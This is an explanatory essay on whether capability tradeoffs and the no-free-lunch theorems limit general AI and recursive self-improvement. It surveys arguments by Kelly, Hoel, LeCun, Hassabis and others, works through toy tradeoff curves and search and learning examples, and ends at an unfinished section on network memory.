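# Capability Tradeoffs as a Limit on General AI Self-Improvement

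## The claim that every gain in ability has a cost

A capability tradeoff occurs when getting better at one task makes a mind or program worse at another. Such tradeoffs are common in engineering and biology. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that every gain in one ability causes a loss in another, so no AI could surpass humans at everything or keep improving all of its own abilities. Their critics mostly accept that tradeoffs exist but doubt that they limit AI anywhere near the human level.

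The dispute bears on recursive self-improvement, a loop in which an AI helps build a better AI, which is then better at building AI. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) describes the common expectation that each generation of models will be better than the last at building its successor, so fully automating AI research could make ability grow exponentially. Reed doubts that this alone would produce superintelligence in every domain. Writers on the subject also disagree about whether takeoff, the period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, would last weeks or many years. If every improvement damaged another important skill, the loop would shift ability from one skill to another without adding much overall.

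### How AI systems acquire skills

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers use a training procedure that gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs, rather than programming each skill by hand. For a language model, training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers then compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

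All these stages adjust the same parameters, so a tradeoff is at least possible. A change that helps with algebra may disturb numbers that good poetry depended on. According to the second International AI Safety Report (2026), improvements increasingly come from the stages after pretraining, and performance remains "jagged", with leading systems failing at some seemingly simple tasks. But a system's capability profile (its pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks) can be uneven without a tradeoff, because a weak skill may never have been strong, and perhaps nobody tried to train it.

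### Kelly and Hoel

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave the claim its best-known popular form in *The AI Cargo Cult*, which the magazine published on 25 April 2017. The essay also appears on his own site as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. Kelly rejects five assumptions behind the expectation of superhuman AI. His argument about tradeoffs grows out of his view that intelligence has no single scale. He writes that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in one correct order, and that a squirrel remembers the places of several thousand acorns, which no human could do. He sees a mind as a bundle of many kinds of thinking, some strong and some weak. He then adds an engineer's maxim: "You cannot optimize every dimension. You can only have tradeoffs." He compares an all-purpose mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs adequately but none excellently.

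Even if intelligence has many dimensions, it does not follow that a gain in one requires a loss in another. A builder can improve both a house's insulation and its roof. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper from February 2026, rejects the idea of intelligence as one linear quantity, as Kelly does, but it also holds that a blunder on an obvious task does not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. Kelly supports the tradeoff mainly with an analogy to physical machines. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class outdo any human body, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. This describes only what engineers have built so far, and they had little reason to build a machine that could.

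Kelly also asks what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence "is not us", or is not just slightly above us, but he gives no positive evidence that the limit is that low. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on a blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, found his case unconvincing and judged it almost certain that machine intelligence would one day surpass human intelligence.

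Kelly's later writing still treats intelligence as having many dimensions but puts less emphasis on tradeoffs between them. *The Periodic Table of Cognition* (September 2025) compares intelligence to a chemical compound of perhaps dozens or hundreds of elements, which different minds combine in different strengths. The comparison does not fix the total amount, so a mind could have more of one element without having less of another. In *Three Modes of Cognition* (February 2026), he wrote that language models had far more book knowledge than humans but still lacked a reliable grasp of the physical world and the ability to keep learning on the job. He attributed the missing ability to learn to the fact that nobody had yet devised the software for it, and did not describe it as a tradeoff for book knowledge.

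In July 2017, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel took up Kelly's argument and centred it on the tradeoff. His essay, since republished in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, contrasts two views of intelligence. On what he calls the deistic view, intelligence is a dial that runs from rocks through mice and Einstein to something near omniscience. On the evolutionary view, which he prefers, each intelligence adapts to a small region of the space of all possible problems, as a species adapts to a niche.

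Hoel cites the no-free-lunch theorem, a proof that all learning or search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. Because the real world does not present every possible problem equally often, he relies instead on a looser "No Free Lunch principle" that would apply across evolution, learning and engineering. Under this principle, a change to a brain or network that helps with current problems "will necessarily decrease" its capability on others. He supports it by analogy with a superorganism fitter in every environment than whatever now lives there. It would resist heat better than bacteria at deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade, divide faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel argues that one can define such a creature but nobody could build it, and that the same is true of a superintelligence.

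His evidence from AI supports a much weaker claim. He points to the difficulty, notorious at the time, of getting a network trained on one task to do well on another, and to work by the games researcher Julian Togelius in which no simple game-playing program did well across a range of computer games. These examples show only that the systems' abilities were narrow. They don't show that gaining one ability made a system worse at something else, since a program that no one designed for a given game had no skill at that game to lose.

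In a note later added to the republished essay, Hoel grants that single agents now do very well at multiple tasks without the switching between modules that he had described, and he says he expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. He still thinks "true superintelligence" is impossible. In another essay, *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he writes that getting more intelligent at one thing "often" makes a mind worse at another. This is a much weaker claim than saying it necessarily does, because a self-improving system could avoid frequent losses by choosing the improvements that don't cause them.

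A reader commenting on Hoel's essay raised the objection that much of the later argument depends on. The reader wrote that there may well be a boundary where any improvement in one category must come at the expense of others, but that humans could be a long way from it. Humans beat lizards at a huge variety of problems despite the no-free-lunch theorems, just as machines can be very fast by human standards despite the limit set by the speed of light. Hoel compared this to strapping a corkscrew to a sledgehammer and calling the result a tool that does everything. The reader answered that a computer does not need a separate part for each job, because it can write a chess program when it needs to play chess, just as a key-copying machine can cut any key without containing them all.

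The software point seems right, although writing and running the chess program takes time and memory. Hoel distinguished "superhuman" ability, which he did not rule out, from superintelligence, which he took to mean an unlimited genie. Given that distinction, his principle does not exclude most of what worries people about self-improving AI.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a longer early response by a blogger whom commenters address as Kaura, accepts that an artificial system will eventually face tradeoffs and asks where the human ones come from. Many come from biological constraints, such as energy use, heat and a skull that must fit through a birth canal, which tell us little about the limits on a machine in a data centre. Kaura adds that among most people mental abilities rise and fall together, which fits poorly with the idea that improving one skill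 weakens another. A machine might also switch between styles of thinking to suit each task, which would make many tradeoffs temporary.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

The argument returned to prominence in December 2025, between two leading figures in the field. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said humans seem general to themselves, but "it's simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory and speed to search through many lines of play. In an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he had called the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) a misnomer because human intelligence is "quite specialized".

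Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange. Hassabis conceded that, in practice, the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns. But he described both the human brain and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Hassabis argued that such a system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all. A month later, according to Fortune (2026), he called existing AI systems "nowhere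 near" human-level AGI.

LeCun and three co-authors replied in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments, and read Hassabis's general intelligence as the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They say humans have neither. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, it has finite memory, time and attention, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They think people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

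Both sides agree that a finite mind must specialise to some extent, but they measure generality against different things. Goldfeder and colleagues compare human abilities with the space of all possible functions, most of which are useless. An "infinitesimal fraction" of that space could still contain every task that a person, a company or an AI laboratory would ever care about. Hassabis's Turing-machine argument is also incomplete. It covers what a system could learn with enough memory and time, but not how gaining one skill affects another when memory and time are limited. Neither argument settles whether an AI that gets better at mathematics must get worse at law.

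Goldfeder and colleagues make a more qualified case than their title suggests. They argue that finite energy spread over endless tasks leaves almost nothing for each, that organisms and firms specialise under competition, and that learning tasks together can cause negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a system worse at another. Their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. But they acknowledge that joint learning can help when tasks share an underlying structure. On their account, a combined system could also match the protein specialist while being good at laundry if it specialised internally, for example by routing each query to a dedicated part of the network.

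They want the field to aim for a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks beyond those, with progress measured by how fast the system learns. That goal does not rule out one AI outdoing people at everything. Writing in *Dædalus* about models of proteins, LeCun (2026) describes the successful ones as very specialised and mentions the hope of more generic models in future, which would mean that today's specialisation partly reflects the current state of the art.

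### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that every gain in ability has a cost can mean at least three things, and writers on both sides tend to switch between them.

The strongest form of the claim is that a gain on one task necessarily brings a loss on another, whatever the resources or method. Some tradeoffs are necessary in this sense. Suppose a program must interpret the date 03/04 without knowing who wrote it, and one test marks its answers by the American convention and another by the British. Its scores on the two tests cannot add up to more than 100%, however large the program is. Telling the program the writer's country removes the conflict. Showing that a tradeoff is necessary requires a proof, or an argument as rigorous as this one, whose assumptions hold for tasks that people care about. Experiments are not enough, because a system may fail to excel at both tasks only because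 its network is too small or its training was poor. The universal claim is also hard to refute, because when a system improves with no visible loss, a defender can always say that the loss fell on some task nobody measured. Such a loss would not prevent the system from improving itself.

A more modest version of the claim is that skills compete for a fixed budget of parameters, data and computing power, so past some point one skill can improve only if another gets worse. The right evidence would come from a controlled experiment. Researchers would hold the budget constant, vary how much of it each task receives, try several good training methods, and find that none of them avoids the loss. They would then enlarge the budget and check whether the loss shrinks. The remark about proteins and laundry is a claim of this kind, because Goldfeder and colleagues make it conditional on limited resources.

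The weakest form of the claim concerns a side effect of one training method. A developer who fine-tunes a model only on medical questions may find that it has become worse at programming. Researchers call this loss of an earlier skill during later training on something else "forgetting". The developer can test whether the method is at fault by changing it while keeping the budget the same. If mixing some programming examples into the medical ones prevents the loss, the procedure was at fault, and a system able to improve its own training could learn to avoid it.

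Neither diminishing returns nor opportunity costs make an existing skill worse, though both can look like tradeoffs. With diminishing returns, each further unit of effort produces a smaller improvement than the one before, so progress slows. An opportunity cost is a gain forgone because effort, data or compute went elsewhere. If a laboratory spends a year on coding and its model's poetry stays exactly as good as before, the opportunity cost is the improvement in poetry that the same work could have produced. Both can slow self-improvement a great deal, but neither supports the view that improvement in one area must cause decline in another.

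### A tradeoff curve for two skills

A small model makes these distinctions exact. Let x and y be a system's scores on two skills, neither of them negative, and suppose that with given resources and methods the system can reach any combination that satisfies

x² + y² ≤ R².

R stands for how much the available resources and methods allow. The reachable combinations of the two skills fill a quarter of a disc. Its outer edge is the tradeoff curve, where neither skill can rise without the other falling.

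If R = 5, a system at (3, 3) lies inside the curve, because 3² + 3² = 18, which is less than 25. It can gain a full point of x without losing any y by moving to (4, 3), which is on the curve because 16 + 9 = 25. To raise x further, to 4.5, it must let y fall to √(25 − 20.25), or about 2.18, so it loses about 0.82 of a point of y for half a point of x. Along the curve, each small gain in x lowers y by about x/y times as much, and this ratio keeps rising as x grows, from about 1.33 at (4, 3) to about 2.06 at (4.5, 2.18).

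If R grows to 6, through more hardware, better data or a better algorithm, a system with x at 4.5 can have y at √(36 − 20.25), or about 3.97. Both scores are higher than they were at (4, 3), although the tradeoff remains and the new curve has the same shape as the old one. To reach x = 4.5 while keeping y at 3, the system needs only R = √29.25, or about 5.41, an increase of about 8 per cent.

A careless round of fine-tuning might take the system from (3, 3) to (4, 2). That point is still inside the curve for R = 5, so the lost point of y is a side effect that a better available method would have avoided. A team with time for only one project might choose (4, 3) over (3, 4), and the point of y it never gained is an opportunity cost. If each further unit of R took ten times as much compute as the last, returns would diminish steeply, but the curve would still move outwards. A necessary tradeoff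 is a boundary that no added resources or new method can move, like the 100% ceiling on the two date tests.

The circle is only an illustration. There are thousands of real skills, and no one knows the shape of their joint limit. Where tasks share structure, a gain in one may raise the other for a long way before the two compete. But the example shows why a tradeoff curve alone cannot rule out general self-improvement. An AI that starts inside the curve can improve at both skills until it reaches the edge, and an AI that does useful research on hardware, data or training methods is working on R itself. Researchers still need to find out how far inside the curve present systems lie and how much each round of self-improvement moves the curve.

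## Proofs that no method is best at every problem

The no-free-lunch theorems, which both Hoel and Hassabis invoked, are the usual candidates for a proof that gains necessarily bring losses. Of the two main theorems, both from the 1990s, one covers learning from examples and the other covers searching for the best option among many.

### The theorem about learning

In supervised learning, a program receives some inputs with their correct labels, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", and must guess the labels of other inputs. A problem is a function that assigns one label to each possible input, and a learning method is a rule that turns the labelled examples into guesses about the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, trace the result that no method is best at every problem to papers by David Wolpert from 1992 onwards and to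 a 1994 paper by Schaffer, who presented it as a "conservation law for generalization performance". Wolpert gave his fullest treatment in 1996.

Suppose there are finitely many inputs and K possible labels. Someone picks a function from inputs to labels at random, with every function equally likely, and reveals its labels for some of the inputs. A method's error is the share of the remaining inputs that it labels wrongly. The theorem is that every method has the same expected error, (K − 1)/K, which is one half when there are two labels.

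Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a short proof in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. Picking a function uniformly at random is equivalent to choosing each input's label with a separate roll of a fair K-sided die. The labels already revealed therefore carry no information about the others, so any guess for an unseen input is right with probability 1/K. Averaging over the unseen inputs gives every program an expected accuracy of 1/K.

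Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate a version in which the labels arrive one at a time. Each morning for three days, someone guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was on earlier days. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Each rule is perfect in exactly one history and wrong every day in one other. It makes one mistake in three of the remaining histories and two mistakes in the other three.

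The theorem assumes that all functions are equally likely, that only unseen inputs count towards the error, and that all mistakes are equally bad. The result can fail under other ways of scoring mistakes. Practitioners normally choose between learning methods by cross-validation, which means holding back part of their data and keeping whichever method predicts that part best. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) showed that, under the theorem's assumptions, keeping the method that predicts the held-back data worst does just as well on average.

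### A case with three inputs

There are eight possible functions that assign the label 0 or 1 to each of three inputs. Suppose a program sees the first two labels and must guess the third. It could follow the rule "repeat" and guess that the third label equals the second, or follow the rule "switch" and guess that it differs.

| Labels of the three inputs | "Repeat" | "Switch" | Probability, all functions equally likely | Probability, constant functions favoured |
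|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | right | wrong | 12.5% | 30% |
| 0, 0, 1 | wrong | right | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| 0, 1, 0 | wrong | right | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| 0, 1, 1 | right | wrong | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| 1, 0, 0 | right | wrong | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| 1, 0, 1 | wrong | right | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| 1, 1, 0 | wrong | right | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| 1, 1, 1 | right | wrong | 12.5% | 30% |

If the first two labels are both 0, only the top two functions remain possible. If all eight functions were equally likely at the start, these two are still equally likely, so "repeat" is right half the time.

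Now suppose that the two constant functions share 60% of the probability and the other six share 40%. After the labels 0 and 0, "repeat" is right with probability 30/(30 + 6.67), or about 82%, and "switch" is right about 18% of the time. Over all the functions, "repeat" is right about 73% of the time. It still fails on the same four functions as before, but those functions are now less likely to occur.

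### The theorem about search

A search program tries to find an input for which a function has a high or low value, such as the delivery route with the lowest cost. It tries one input, sees the value, and uses what it has seen so far to choose the next. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that, over all functions from a finite set of inputs X to a finite set of values Y, any two search methods a and b produce every sequence of values equally often. If d is a sequence of m values and P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a produces it on the function f, then

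Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where both sums run over every function f.

The reason is much the same as for learning. If all functions are equally likely, the first value is equally likely to be any member of Y, whichever input the program tries. The second input is new, so its value is independent of the first value. After m steps, each possible sequence of values has probability 1/|Y|^m, where |Y| is the number of possible values, whichever method is used. Any score that depends only on the values found therefore has the same average for all methods. A program that always moves towards higher values finds the maximum no sooner, on average, than one that always moves towards lower values.

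Wolpert and Macready wrote that a method good at one class of problems "necessarily pays for that" on the remaining ones. Their theorem still allows some improvements without a loss, because it compares methods only by the number of different inputs tried and does not cover running time. Rewriting a search to run twice as fast therefore improves it on every problem. Wolpert and Macready also pointed out that many real programs waste effort by returning to inputs they have already tried, and that any such program would become more efficient by remembering those inputs. This takes some memory, but it doesn't make the search worse on any function.

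The offsetting losses may also be small and spread over many problems. Wolpert and Macready showed that one method can beat another by a wide margin on some functions without ever losing by the same margin on any other. Their averages still match because the first method loses slightly on a great many functions. Even if every problem were equally likely, a large gain on one problem would not have to come with a large loss on another.

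### Failing somewhere and paying for a gain

Some versions of the theorem don't use an average. In their 2014 textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that every learner fails on some task at which another learner succeeds. In the detailed version given by Sterkenburg and Grünwald, the learner sees examples covering no more than half of the possible inputs, and its error now counts all inputs, including those it has seen. On some task, its expected error is then at least one quarter, while another learner makes no errors.

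To see where the quarter comes from, suppose a coin flip decides the label of each input. The learner has not seen at least half of the inputs, and it gets half of those wrong on average, so its average error over all possible labellings is at least a quarter. Its error must therefore be at least that large on some labelling. The rival that solves this task could be a program with that labelling built in, which it outputs whatever data it receives.

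So every learner has a weakness, but that doesn't mean that fixing one weakness creates another of the same size. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) collects results about programs that try to predict each next digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. A program succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Every program fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on, since the successes can be listed one by one and the failures are too numerous for any list. But the paper also quotes an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that for every such program there is another that can learn everything the first can "and more besides".

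One can build Putnam's better machine directly from any prediction program T. The construction uses a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what T would predict, so T gets every digit wrong. The improved program predicts this sequence for as long as the data match it, and copies T forever after the first mismatch. It therefore learns both this sequence and everything T could learn. It makes at most one more wrong guess than T, at the mismatch.

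The gain is small too, since the construction adds only one sequence. But one can repeat it without end, and no program in the series is the best. Belot calls such results "better-but-no-best". He also proves that for some kinds of prediction every method has an "evil twin", a method that succeeds only where the first fails. Having such a twin does not prevent a method from being improved.

### When all search methods tie

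The search theorem also holds for some smaller collections of problems. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that all search methods perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that if any function in the set has its values reshuffled among its inputs, the resulting function is also in the set.

In the case with three inputs, the functions (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) form a closed set. A program looking for the 1 needs two tries on average, whatever order it checks the inputs in. If (1, 0, 0) never occurs, the set is no longer closed. A program that begins with the third input and continues with the second then needs 1.5 tries on average, and one that begins with the first input needs 2.5.

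Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, give a formula for how rare closed sets are. Of all the non-empty sets of functions from X to Y, the fraction closed under permutation is

(2^C − 1) / (2^(|Y|^|X|) − 1),

where C is the number of different ways the values can be distributed, ignoring which input has which. With three inputs and two values, C is 4, so 15 of the 255 possible sets are closed, or about 6%. With four inputs the fraction is 31 in 65,535. With ten it is about 1 in 10^305.

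The problems people face in practice are not a set drawn at random, so this count alone proves little about them. Igel and Toussaint therefore add an argument about structure. Most real search problems have some notion of nearness. Two delivery routes, for example, are near each other if they differ only in the order of two stops. Suppose the best option in a class of problems is never right next to the worst. Some reshufflings of the values would put them next to each other, so the class is not closed under permutation. Limiting how many separate low points a function can have also prevents closure, provided the limit excludes the most rugged functions.

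Igel and Toussaint also extend the theorem to unequal probabilities. All search methods tie if and only if any two functions that take each value the same number of times are equally likely. Methods can therefore tie even when some problems are more common than others. The example in which constant functions share 60% of the probability still meets the condition, because the three functions with a single 1 are equally likely, as are the three with two 1s. Knowing that constant functions are common helps a program predict the third label, but it doesn't help it decide where to look for a 1. Even when the condition fails, Igel and Toussaint say only that a "Free Appetizer" is possible.

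### Structure in real data

How much the learning theorem limits practical systems depends on how closely real problems resemble randomly chosen functions. Researchers measure this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. A very short program can produce a string of a million 1s, but a record of a million coin flips almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record itself. At most about one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, so a function drawn uniformly at random typically has no pattern to learn.

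Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, turn this into a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. They take n inputs with labels drawn at random from C classes and consider a classifier p, a program that gives each label a probability. They measure its error by cross-entropy, which is high when the classifier gave a low probability to the correct label and equals ln C for random guessing. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

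cross-entropy ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c),

where K(p) is the length of the shortest program for the classifier and c is a constant. As n grows, the subtracted term shrinks towards zero, so no classifier of limited length can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof uses the fact that a classifier that predicts labels better than chance can also compress them. Random labels cannot be compressed by much, so a classifier that predicts them must itself be about as long as the savings.

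The same connection gives a test for real data. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on a range of datasets and used the networks' predictions to compress the labels. For a fair comparison, they counted the network itself as part of the compressed size. The labels of most tabular datasets still took up far less space than they would without a pattern. The labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, shrank as well. The researchers could therefore reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that these labels were drawn uniformly at random.

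Goldblum and colleagues then asked whether the patterns in unrelated fields have enough in common for one learner to exploit them. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a picture with one pixel per column, and trained a small convolutional network to predict the labels from these pictures. The network performed well, even though such networks rely on nearby pixels being related and these were not. They attribute nearly all of this success to a general preference for simple solutions. Large language models seem to share this preference. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and the preference for simple sequences was stronger in its larger versions.

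Another experiment by Goldblum and colleagues comes closer to testing a tradeoff. GoogLeNet, a small image network, does well on the CIFAR collections and poorly on the much larger ImageNet, while the larger network ViT-B/16 has the opposite strengths. They trained both and combined their outputs, with a penalty that favoured GoogLeNet unless the data supported relying on ViT-B/16. The combination did well on both small and large datasets, though it needed the parameters and computation of both networks.

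Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems are "not directly" relevant to building real models. Their evidence supports this, but tasks that share structure can still conflict. For example, a very short program can read 03/04 as an American date, and another can read it as a British one, but no program can do both without information about which is wanted. The picture experiment shows that a network built for images could learn tables, but it does not show that one network could learn both kinds of task without doing worse at either.

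### Occam's razor as a starting assumption

Lattimore and Hutter wanted a general assumption that would make learning possible without favouring any particular subject. They chose Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more weight, and made it exact with Ray Solomonoff's formula, the universal prior. Every program that produces a given function adds 2^(−length) to the function's weight, so a program one bit shorter adds twice as much.

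The tie disappears when a rescaled version of these weights replaces the equal ones. Lattimore and Hutter suppose that each input is labeled 0 or 1 and that a program is given all but a fixed number of the labels. If all the given labels are 1, the program predicts 1 for the rest; otherwise it uses a prediction that is no worse than chance. The function "always 1" has a short description, so its weight stays above a fixed level as the number of inputs grows, while the weight of functions that are 1 everywhere except on a few of the unseen inputs shrinks toward zero. With enough inputs, the program's expected error is therefore below one half.

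They call this result "extremely weak", since the error may be only slightly below one half. A stronger method, which chooses the simplest function that fits the known labels, does well on simple problems if the examples are varied enough. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of sixteen inputs, the four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111, where the correct label is the first digit. If a program is given only the first eight inputs, every label is 0, so it predicts 0 for the rest and gets all of them wrong. If a coin flip decides which inputs the program is given, it will very likely find the right rule. No real program can follow this method exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. But an assumption about simplicity alone can favour some learners over others, with no knowledge of the subject.

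In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Samuel Rathmanner and Hutter go further and call the assumption of no structure "misguided". Wolpert disputes this framing in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), replying that Lattimore and Hutter simply assume one particular distribution over problems, which is consistent with his theorems. He also denies that the theorems are a reason to treat all problems as equally likely. He uses the uniform distribution as a tool for working out what other assumptions imply. He argues that a method's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it will face, and that anyone who prefers one method to another is relying on some belief about those problems.

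Both sides accept the same mathematics but disagree about who must justify their assumptions. Wolpert and Macready had argued that even if some problems are more likely than others, that alone is no reason to prefer any method, because all methods tie again when averaged over all possible distributions of problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that giving all distributions equal weight is another uniform assumption, now about distributions instead of problems. They endorse an earlier criticism that a uniform distribution describes a universe in which nobody could learn anything, so it is unsurprising that all learners tie there. They think Wolpert needed to justify the uniform assumption and has not done so.

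They accept a weaker conclusion, that no rule that turns data alone into predictions can succeed wherever some other rule would. But many standard methods take a model as well as data. A model is a set of candidate explanations that the user considers plausible. One such method picks the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. Mathematicians can prove that it does nearly as well as the best candidate in a suitable model, without assuming anything about the universe as a whole. The method stays general because the specialised assumptions go into the model. A system with room to store several models could therefore change the one it uses for chemistry without disturbing the one it uses for law.

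### From the theorems to self-improvement

The learning theorem still applies to a program that rewrites itself. Wolpert notes that a scientist who follows a fixed procedure for choosing among learning methods amounts to a single learning method. The same is true of a program together with its rules for changing itself, so those changes do not improve its performance averaged uniformly over all problems.

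However, a program that rewrites itself may gain every time on the problems it actually meets. Suppose that, of the eight functions in the table, only the four on which "repeat" is right ever occur. A program that starts with "switch" gets the third label wrong every time. If it checks its past results and rewrites itself to use "repeat", it gets the third label right every time. The change also makes it worse at the other four functions, by exactly as much as it improved on the first four, but this doesn't matter because those functions never occur.

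A self-improving program can also get better by collecting information. The learning theorem covers only inputs whose labels the program has not seen. Even with all eight functions equally likely, a program that knows two of the three labels and guesses the last gets 2.5 of them right on average. If it looks up the last label, it gets all three right and loses only the time and memory it uses. Much scientific work is like this, since experiments reveal answers that nobody could have predicted reliably.

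In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) describes a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements, but only after proving that the change will increase its expected success at a stated goal. He argues that the no-free-lunch theorems do not make such universal problem solvers impossible, because the theorems apply only to a very special case in which problems come from uniform distributions on finite spaces. He accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove with its axioms, time and memory. The paper does not show that such a machine would improve quickly, or at all, since useful proofs may be very hard to find.

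The theorems are also too weak to place the limit anywhere near human ability. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, an online explainer, describes a hypothetical AI as capable as the whole world's research and development system, with everyone in it thinking a thousand times faster. The theorem permits such an AI, because it would still do only as well as random guessing when averaged uniformly over all possible problems. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, similarly argues that an AI would only have to do well in our universe, and that the theorems have not stopped humans from exploiting its structure.

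If a tie over all possible problems ruled out machines that are better than humans at the tasks that matter, it would also wrongly rule out humans who are better than lizards, the example that Hoel's reader gave. When all possible problems are weighted equally, humans must be worse than lizards at some other set of problems, but most of those problems have no pattern, and being bad at them has not harmed humans.

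Hoel moves from the theorem to a looser principle, which makes his claim more relevant to real minds but leaves it without a proof. The theorem depends on weighting all problems equally, and no version of it shows that two useful skills must conflict.

The remaining claim is empirical and needs evidence that getting better at one useful task makes a mind worse at others by enough to matter, even with more resources and a better way of learning. Hoel appeals to evolution, learning and engineering, where such evidence might exist. To make the principle testable, its defenders would have to say in advance which tasks a mind should get worse at.

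## What a fixed budget of memory and computation forces

Real problems have patterns that a learner can exploit, but a system with limited memory and computing power may still have to choose which ones to exploit. The simplest argument for this, from Goldfeder and colleagues, is that finite energy spread over endless tasks leaves little for each. This argument is separate from the no-free-lunch theorem, although they present it as another way of framing the theorem. The theorem does not involve energy and holds even for learners with unlimited computing power.

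If a budget E is divided equally among N tasks, each receives E/N. This makes every task hopeless as N grows only if the budget stays fixed and work on one task contributes nothing to the others. The second assumption often fails. For example, the method of long multiplication fits on a page and works for infinitely many pairs of numbers. Even if every new task needs some resources of its own, the total can stay finite. If each task needs half as much as the one before, infinitely many of them together need only twice as much as the first. The argument is also much weaker for a system that has to do only the few thousand tasks people care about.

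*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post from about 2014, illustrates how general minds could be harder to build than specialized ones. It scores minds from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific intelligence and defines a mind's power as the product of the three scores. Suppose that minds scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) take equal effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the specialist is the best choice.

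The post itself raises the main objection, that one could build a generalist by connecting specialists. If (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) combined perfectly into (100, 100, 5), their joint power would be 50,000. The post responds that they might combine badly, into (21, 21, 5), with a power of only 2,205, but it gives no evidence for these numbers. The conclusion depends entirely on how well different skills fit together in one system.

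### What a second task costs

Kolmogorov complexity gives a way to measure how much tasks share. Let K(A) be the length of the shortest program that does task A, and K(B given A) the length of the shortest program that does task B if it can use the program for A. A system that does both needs the program for A and whatever extra instructions B requires, so

K(A and B) ≈ K(A) + K(B given A).

The two sides differ by at most a term that grows with the logarithm of the programs' lengths, which is small relative to those lengths when the programs are long. The saving from sharing is K(B) − K(B given A).

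Adding B to a program for A takes almost no extra code when the program already contains nearly everything B needs. For example, a few lines of code that search a French–English dictionary backwards turn it into an English–French one. The extra length is the full K(B) when the tasks have nothing in common. The telephone directory of Lyon, for instance, does not help anyone write down Osaka's. Most pairs of skills fall somewhere between. Someone who knows Italian can reuse much of its grammar in Spanish but still has to learn many new words.

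Suppose each task takes 100 units of memory by itself, and 80 of those units can be shared by all tasks. Then N tasks take 80 + 20N units instead of 100N. A memory of 1,000 units holds 10 tasks without sharing and 46 with it. A 47th task needs 20 more units, which have to come from a larger memory or from dropping another task.

The program for B never has to use the program for A, so having A's program available never makes B's noticeably longer. As long as there is room, storing a second task does not require a system to get worse at the first. If a network does get worse, the cause must be something description length does not measure. Training may have failed to find the short combined program, that program may run too slowly, or the two tasks may require contradictory answers, as the two date tests do.

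### How many facts fit in a network

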